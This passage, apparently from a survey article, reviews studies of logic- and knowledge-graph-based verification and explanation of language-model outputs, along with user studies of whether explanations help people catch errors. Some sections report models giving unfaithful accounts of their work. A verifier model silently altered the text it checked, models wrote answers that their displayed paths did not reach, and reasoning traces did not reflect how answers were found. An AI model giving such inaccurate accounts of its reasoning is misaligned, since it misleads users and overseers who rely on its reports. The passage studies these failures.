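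All 52 errors came from ambiguous sentences. In five, of the form "Some A saw every B", FOL-Proof certified a reading that people do accept, in which a different A may have seen each B. The other 47 are more troubling, because it certified "Some A is not B" as meaning that no A is B, and "As are not B" as meaning only that not every A is B. Under the latter reading, "Sale items are not returnable" could mean that at least one sale item isn't returnable, which would not settle the question about the lamp.

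Clark and Katz say that counting all of these as genuine ambiguities would raise the accuracy to 100%, but they admit that speakers don't normally intend the readings in those 47 cases. For a customer who relies on the answer, these readings are errors. The grammar can list a sentence's possible meanings, but it can't determine which one the writer intended.

### How much English the grammar covers

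These error rates apply to a narrow kind of English. A typical ProofWriter sentence reads "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Even on such sentences, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the benchmark's own correct formulas. The ProofWriter row in the table has no abstentions because Clark and Katz used only the 4,602 of the 8,049 sentences that the program supports.

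FOL-Proof also needs a separate set of conventions for each benchmark, since "the cat" names an individual in one and "cat" is a property in another. A language model helped draft these conventions, and the researchers then tested and fixed them. The program's basic rules exclude words such as "may" and most statements about time, so it would probably abstain on the shop's return rule, even though that is an ordinary 12-word sentence.

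The cost of abstaining grows when a question depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz had a reasoning program answer the benchmarks' questions from the translated premises, using three policies for choosing formulas. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were correct:

| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula that runs | 90%, 85% | 96%, 88% | 52%, 99% |
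| Certified if possible, otherwise unchecked | 90%, 88% | 97%, 96% | 87%, 100% |
| Certified only | 26%, 100% | 70%, 100% | 57%, 100% |

With certified formulas only, every answer was correct, but the program answered only a quarter of the ProofWriter questions, because one uncertified premise is enough to block an answer. If a question needed 20 premises and each had an independent 95% chance of certification, all 20 would pass only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. The middle policy is often a better compromise. On PrOntoQA, the program answered many more questions under that policy, all correctly.

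A rejected formula can also go back to the model for correction. In 500 such cases, the model had up to three further attempts. It produced a certified formula 4.8% of the time when told only that its formula had failed, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when shown the closest readings from the grammar. In the last condition, though, the grammar had already produced the translation, and the model only had to copy or adapt a formula.

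### A verifier that changed the text it was checking

Some requirements don't need a grammar because a program can check them directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a verifier that tests whether a model's output follows its instructions. An instruction might ask for a cheerful paragraph about education that mentions teachers and is under 100 words.

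A language model splits the instruction into separate requirements and writes a formula that combines them. It writes a short Python program to check the word limit and the mention of teachers, and prompts a language model to judge the tone and topic. A solver then combines the results.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a good output that it fails. With GPT-4.1, the counts were:

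| Verifier | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge, basic prompt | 347 | 2 |
| Several GPT-4.1 roles in debate | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without Python checks | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

NSVIF passed 5.4% of the bad outputs and failed 4.6% of the good ones. The published error rates of 2.8% and 2.2% are lower because they are shares of all 820 outputs. Much of the improvement came from the Python checks. GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the length of a text, whereas a program counts the words.

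All 23 false positives occurred because GPT-4.1, which had to copy the output into the Python check, changed the text. The altered text met the requirements, so the program correctly approved something the original model had not written. This is a hallucination inside the system meant to catch errors. It seems easy to prevent, because ordinary software could pass the original text to the check.

Most of the false negatives came from the model's own judgments. In 12 cases it misjudged a requirement such as tone or topic, and in four it failed to write a working program and had to judge the output itself. One false negative was a formalization error, in which the model added a requirement that the instruction didn't contain. The last was another copying error.

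NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the same model used as a plain judge. The model confused the two kinds of requirement in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, to check whether a text was about education, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education".

### Truth values from a language model

In the work described so far, the model translates text into logic and the solver reasons from premises that someone else supplied. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning program works with formulas from the start and uses a language model to judge whether each basic statement is true.

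Language models produce contradictory statements, and in classical logic a contradiction lets a solver prove any claim. Suppose the premises include both "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive". The first implies that Valium is addictive or Sydney is the capital of Australia, since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second rules out the first part, so Sydney must be the capital. A paraconsistent logic blocks such proofs, so a contradiction about Valium doesn't affect conclusions about Australia.

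The program asks the model two separate questions about each statement, whether it can verify it and whether it can refute it. The two answers give four possible values:

| Can verify | Can refute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | conflicting evidence |
| no | no | no evidence either way |

The program stores each value so that it can't change in the middle of a proof. Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning method remains sound (it proves only what follows) and complete (it can prove everything that follows) when a language model supplies the values. Neither property makes those values correct. They come from what the model learned in training, so they aren't grounded in evidence unless the system supplies documents with the question.

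The researchers compared the two-question method with asking the model once whether an answer was true or false, using 800 question-answer pairs, half of them wrong, from two factual benchmarks. With the three larger models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 rose from 0.633 to 0.699 on one benchmark and from 0.657 to 0.736 on the other. But the method gave a definite verdict on only 59% and 58% of the pairs, and it took at least twice as long.

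The gain is hard to interpret because the two scores cover different sets of cases. A judge that skips two-fifths of the cases should do better on the rest if it skips the harder ones. Allen and colleagues argue that their method is a better basis for abstaining than a model's stated confidence, which is often unreliable. To show this, they would have to let the single-question judge skip the same number of cases, choosing those where it was least confident.

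The values also depend on the model. On one benchmark, GPT models reported conflicting evidence for 59% of the statements, claiming they could both verify and refute them, and almost never reported a lack of evidence. Claude models reported conflicting evidence for 20% and no evidence for 30%. A report of conflicting evidence may therefore depend more on how a model answers such questions than on the evidence itself.

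To demonstrate the method, Allen and colleagues entered 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, including some rules they knew to be false, such as that benzodiazepines aren't addictive. The program derived 712 statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts, including all 25 statements that an opioid was not addictive and 11 that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma.

A consistency check on the rules alone would have missed these errors. But these were blatant errors about well-known drugs, where a model's knowledge is most reliable. The count of 92 also doesn't measure how many false statements GPT-4o accepted. The model would be much less useful for a new drug or a hospital's private records, as it was for the invented drugs in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's experiment.

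### Valid claims that mislead

A claim that passes the solver can still leave readers with a false belief, even when the premises are true and the translation is perfect. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that this is a systematic weakness of logic-based fact-checking.

In their main example, the record contains one verified statement, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%," and the system has to check the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." The solver approves the claim by the same step that led from Valium to Sydney, because an "or" statement is true if one part is. But people who read "A or B" normally infer that B is possible, so they will think that other European countries may face higher tariffs, which nothing in the record supports.

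Conditionals cause similar trouble. In first-order logic, "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, whether or not A is. The tariff record therefore supports the claim "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." A reader will infer that lower interest rates would prevent the increase. Linguists call this habit of reading "if" as "if and only if" conditional perfection.

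The customer with the lamp makes the same kind of inference when she takes the return rule to forbid returning sale items. The shop presumably wants her to, so a translator should add the prohibition to the formula. The inference from the tariff claim is unwarranted, and the checker should flag it. In both cases the literal formula omits something that people take the sentence to mean.

Such claims don't fit the usual definition of hallucination because their literal content is true and supported, but they can do a reader the same harm as a hallucination.

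Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the inferences that people would probably draw from a claim. The solver would then check each inference, and the claim's score would depend on how many the solver could verify. The claim about France and other countries would lose points because the record doesn't support the inference about other countries.

One objection they answer is that a system could require a claim to pass another test besides the solver's. They reply that this would reject reasonable claims. For example, if a record states that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, people will accept that it may also not raise them, although this doesn't follow in standard logic.

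That reply also creates a problem for their proposal. Suppose the claim is "The Federal Reserve may raise interest rates", copied word for word from the record. A model would list "it may not raise them" among the likely inferences, the solver couldn't verify that inference, and the claim would lose points. To avoid this, the method would have to distinguish harmless inferences from misleading ones, which is the original problem.

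Another objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer simple assertions to elaborate "or" statements. Chan and colleagues respond that an automated system could learn to produce whatever gets past a logical filter. A developer might also show users the derivation and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it or notice the problem, and users who asked a language model to read it for them would again depend on the model's judgment.

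The strength of the argument depends on how often such claims occur, which Chan and colleagues don't measure. They point to "or" statements in news reports and official announcements, but they constructed the misleading examples themselves. When the record shows that the tariff is rising for France, there is little reason for a chatbot to mention other countries. The argument also applies only to claims that pass the check. A solver can still catch a claim that contradicts the record, such as that tariffs for France will fall, if the translation is right.

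## What formal grounding does for interpretability

A system that keeps a formal record can show it to the user as an explanation. For example, the customer who asks whether she can return her lamp could get the answer "No" along with the shop's rule about sale items. Developers often call such a system interpretable, but the word covers three different claims:

- **A person can read the record.** The customer understands the rule.
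- **The record caused the output.** The chatbot answered "No" because of the rule, and a different rule could have changed the answer.
- **The record helps people catch errors.** When the answer is wrong, more customers notice if they can see the rule.

A chatbot could display a clear rule that had no effect on its answer. A 500-step proof could fully determine an answer even if nobody read the proof. A readable explanation could make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

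The claims therefore need different evidence. Researchers have to change the record and see whether the output changes to test causation, and have people judge right and wrong answers with and without the record to test whether it helps them.

### Which records determine the output

Some systems guarantee by their design that the record determines the output, but no design can guarantee that people will catch more errors.

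| Record | Can a person read it? | Does it determine the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that generate the text | Yes, with some programming | Yes |
| A solver's proof | Yes, with some logic | It determines the verdict, but not a model's summary of it |
| A graph path that ends at the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Triples in the prompt | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Reasoning written by the model | Yes | Not necessarily |
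| Features inside the model | Only after someone labels them | Researchers have to test this |

Generated rule code is the clearest case, as Lango and Dušek's line-deletion test showed.

Proofs can also show how strongly the record supports an answer. In Coppola's reasoning program, each rule has a weight: 0.99 for "always", 0.9 for "usually" and 0.5 for "sometimes". If several rules support a statement $p$, the program combines them as

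$$P(p) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - w_i\,P(g_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$ and $P(g_i)$ is the probability that its conditions hold. If the conditions of one "usually" rule and one "sometimes" rule certainly hold, the result is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. A reader who finds this too high can look up the two rules and dispute one of them.

The program returns a probability of 0.5 both when it can't find a proof and when it applies a single "sometimes" rule whose conditions certainly hold. A reader therefore needs the proof to tell "unknown" from "an even chance". Coppola did not test whether readers can use these proofs.

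Triples in a prompt come with no such guarantee. Canedo's strict prompt told models to quote the triples they had used, and a program calculated what share of the quoted triples were in the prompt. The average was about 91% when all the supplied triples were relevant, so the models rarely invented evidence, but they could have recalled an answer from memory and then copied a triple.

Models sometimes answer from memory even when the prompt contains triples. In Canedo's test with triples from another question, models that could use their own knowledge scored an F1 of 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The unrelated triples can't have produced the correct answers.

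The citation score can also rise while accuracy falls. Asking for the triples before the answer raised the score by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021.

A better test would remove the cited triple from the prompt and run the model again. If the answer changed, the triple affected it. If it stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have used the triple when it was there and its memory when it wasn't.

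### Comparing written reasoning with graph paths

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024; not the team that tested AMR) checks such reasoning against Freebase. One of its examples asks who Justin Bieber's brother is. A valid path goes from Justin Bieber to his father, Jeremy Bieber, then to another of Jeremy's children, Jaxon Bieber.

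The models wrote their steps in a fixed format, and a program looked for the triple most similar to each step. A path was valid if every step had a close enough match, the steps connected, and the last one reached a correct answer. These are F1 scores out of 100 for three of the six models:

| Model | CWQ, answers | CWQ, reasoning | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
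| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

GrailQA is another set of questions about Freebase. The average gap between the two scores was about 16 points on each benchmark. Dividing the gap by the answer score gives a rough estimate of the share of right answers reached by wrong steps, if both scores count responses in the same way. By this estimate, about 26% of ChatGPT's right answers on CWQ and 82% of those on GrailQA lacked a valid path.

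These estimates are probably too high. Two experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses and disagreed with about 14% of the program's "unfaithful" verdicts. A true step can also fail the test if Freebase lacks the fact, because the researchers assume that Freebase is complete.

They also conclude that the gap grows with model size. This roughly fits the GrailQA results, but on CWQ the much smaller Vicuna had a larger gap than ChatGPT (28.6 points versus 12.7).

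The method has a more basic limitation as a test of explanations, because a valid path shows that the written steps are true and connected but not that they caused the answer. The model might have recalled "Jaxon Bieber" first and then written a plausible path to him.

### When the path is the answer

One way to avoid this problem is to use the end of the path as the answer. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, did this with small current models. At each step, the program listed triples leading from the current entity, and the model chose one and decided whether to stop. The entity where it stopped was the answer, so the answer couldn't disagree with the path.

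They compared this with a search system modelled on an earlier program, Think-on-Graph. In the search system, the model explores the graph, keeps the most promising path and then writes an answer freely. The results for 1,504 questions were:

| Model | Right answer by following a path | Search path ended at a right answer | Right answer written after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4% | 30.3% | 48.3% |
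| Qwen3 8B | 82.4% | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8% | 28.9% | 41.2% |

After searching, all three models wrote more right answers than their paths had reached. For Qwen3, the difference is 15.3 percentage points, so at least

$$\frac{70.0 - 54.7}{70.0} \approx 22\%$$

of its right answers came with a path that ended somewhere else. The same calculation gives at least 37% for Ministral and 30% for Gemma. The true shares could be higher, because some paths may have reached the right entity before the model wrote a wrong answer.

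Not all of these correct answers came from memory. A path that goes one step too far still passes through the correct entity, and the model may have read the answer there. But a user who took the end of the displayed path as the reason for the answer would have been misled.

All three models were more accurate when the path determined the answer than when they wrote freely, but the prompts also differed. The path-following prompt included a solved example, and without it Qwen3 scored 68.1%, slightly below its 70.0% with search.

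A path can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where a singer was born, and the singer lives in the capital. The path "singer, lives in, city" gives the right answer but doesn't fit the question. A reader could notice the mismatch, which is an advantage of a readable path.

Hernandez and colleagues measured such mismatches by counting how many triples someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn a path into the reference path. For comparison, they cite a program that knows the right answers and takes the shortest path to one. Its paths differed from the reference paths by an average of 1.67 changes, and the reference paths average only about 2.5 triples.

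Higher accuracy can also come with worse paths. On questions about a family of 24 people, Ministral answered 94% correctly and Gemma 91%, but Gemma's paths were closer to the reference. On the larger graph, adding a solved example raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 25.7% to 35.1% but made its paths slightly worse.

### Measuring which answers came from the graph

Some systems answer one part of a question from a knowledge graph and another from the model's memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives this example: "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?"

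A system might find the directors by following the graph and then ask the model which of them are American. The model might include Tom Hooper, who is British. Every triple shown to the user could be true, and the error would still be invisible because the system used no triple about nationality.

Their own system finds a second path, from the directors to their nationality, and runs both paths as one query. If it can't find the second path, the model chooses among the directors from memory. If the first path also fails, the model answers the whole question from memory. The program records which of these happened and scores the answer 1, 0.5 or 0 accordingly. The average score is the "knowledge-grounded rate".

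With GPT-4.1 mini on CWQ, the rate was 69.1% for their system but 30.3% and 37.1% for two earlier ones. On WebQSP, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of 47.7 without using a graph, so its rate was zero. The model can therefore answer many questions correctly without a graph, so accuracy doesn't show whether a system used one.

The rate is useful because it comes from what the program did instead of from the model's account of it. However, the rate is hard to interpret because an answer that came partly from the graph scores 0.5. A rate of 37.1% could mean that 37% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 74% came partly from the graph.

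The researchers also multiply the rate by F1 to get a single score for accuracy and grounding. If half of the answers are right and half come from the graph, the product is 0.25 whether the two halves contain the same answers or entirely different ones. The score therefore can't be used to tell what share of the right answers the graph supports. They designed both measures alongside the system that scores best on them, so an independent test would be valuable.

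### Interpreting a model without annotations

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model without building a formal record. The best example is Ferrando and colleagues' work on features for known and unknown names, because they changed the features directly and the model's answers changed. Distributional Semantics Tracing does not change features directly, and a citation to a triple provides no comparable evidence of what caused an answer.

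Such features can help a developer understand why a model tends to guess about an unfamiliar basketball player, but they don't give a user the player's date of birth or a source for it. A label such as "unknown name" is also a researcher's interpretation, based on the examples that activate the feature.

A model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, is much easier to use because anyone can read it. But in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite experiments in which models reached correct answers even though their traces had no clear meaning. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries, not the original traces. Users may therefore be reading a summary of a trace that didn't reliably show how the model found its answer.

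Producing longer traces evidently helped some models, since more thinking greatly reduced their errors on the questions about scientists. But it may have helped in ways that a reader can't infer from the words.

Formal records and internal methods could work together. A record can supply the evidence for an answer, and researchers can then intervene inside the model to test whether it used that evidence. If a system answers by running a query, the intervention is needed only to find out why the model wrote that query.

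### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Few experiments seem to have counted the errors people catch when shown a knowledge-graph path or a solver's proof. The closest evidence is about other kinds of explanation.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested a graph of arithmetic. One of their problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In the graph, each box contains a quantity, such as the number of tiles or the width, and the links between boxes are calculations.

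The study had 125 participants, each assigned to one of four formats. They judged whether each of ten worked solutions was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step. Planted errors included a wrong unit conversion and a missing step.

| Format | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
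| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph raised detection by 12 points compared with ordinary text, but much of this gain probably came from features that all three interactive formats shared. These were a summary of the problem, coloured variables and buttons for moving through the solution. The graph beat interactive text, which also had them, by only five points. The time differences were also small.

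These participants could check every step because they only needed school arithmetic. A reader can't check that Lenin married Nadezhda Krupskaya by looking at the triple. Also, 90% of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether a graph would lead people to reject good answers.

Palod and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which people couldn't work out the answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The results were:

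| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The third column follows from the other two, since half of the answers were right.)

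An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47%, when given arguments on both sides. But each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace judged answers correctly just as often as people who saw arguments on both sides. The results therefore don't fully support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

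In their introduction, they also claim that traces increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%). The trace greatly increased acceptance of right answers and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Even so, nobody did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so none of these explanations adequately substituted for being able to solve the problem.

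Some indirect evidence suggests that showing sources helps. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues (not the team that audited papers on hallucination) that used general-knowledge questions. In that study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. This is encouraging for evidential grounding, but the sources don't need to be formal records to have this effect.

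Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation is most useful when people can check its steps. A graph path makes it easy to check whether the relations fit the question. For example, someone who asked where a singer was born would notice if the path used "lives in" instead of "born in". But the path doesn't help them spot a false triple unless it links to a source they can read.

To test this, researchers could show people the same answers with a plain citation, a graph path or neither. Half of the answers should be wrong, and some of the wrong ones should have paths made entirely of true triples, as in the question about American directors. This would show whether paths help people tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them more confident.

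### Why "supported" is too coarse

Many systems label each statement as supported or unsupported by a source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that readers also need to know how the source supports each statement.

In one of their examples, a report on an invented company, Acme, includes the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue that quarter. One gave the exact figure, another quoted more of the sentence, and a third said the revenue was "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, leaving out "total".

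All four answers would count as supported under a binary label. But the last one relies on the assumption that the user means total revenue, which could be wrong if the company, like the car dealers, has several kinds of revenue.

The difference is larger if the user asks whether Acme is doing well. The answer depends on which figures matter and how much growth is good. A system could cite a true sentence about revenue to support a judgment that rests mostly on the system's own criteria.

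Sarkar and colleagues propose a set of support relations that would include:

- **Direct quotation:** the answer repeats the source's words.
- **Paraphrase:** the answer restates them.
- **Deduction:** the answer follows from the source.
- **Deduction with an assumption:** the answer follows only if something else is also true.
- **Induction:** the source makes the answer more likely without proving it.

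For example, if the source is "The cat sat on the mat", then "The cat was able to sit" is a deduction. "An animal sat on the mat" also needs the assumption that cats are animals. That assumption is harmless, but a reader may want to check the equivalent assumption in a contract or a medical report.

Formal logic could help to identify some of these relations. Let $c$ be the cat and $m$ the mat. A solver can derive that an animal sat on the mat from

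$$\text{cat}(c), \qquad \text{sat}(c,m), \qquad \forall x\,(\text{cat}(x) \rightarrow \text{animal}(x)).$$

Unlike the first two formulas, the third doesn't come from the source. If the system marks where each formula came from, the proof shows that the answer depends on an added assumption. An interface could display that assumption in plain English, so that readers wouldn't need to understand the formulas, and this would be a better use of a proof than a label reading "verified".

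It would work less well for the question about Acme's performance. A programmer could define "doing well" as revenue growth above 5%, and the proof would show that definition. But logic can't establish that 5% is the right threshold, and the reader may care more about profit or debt.

Sarkar and colleagues present the categories as a starting point and haven't tested them. They acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated assumption, so the number of categories could grow until neither annotators nor readers could use them. An answer may also draw on several passages, some of which contradict each other.

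They plan to have people label examples, measure how often the labelers agree, and drop distinctions that people can't apply reliably or that make no difference to readers. They also worry that the word "supported" discourages people from checking an answer. If so, a more specific label could direct attention to the doubtful step, but readers might also take the detail as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.
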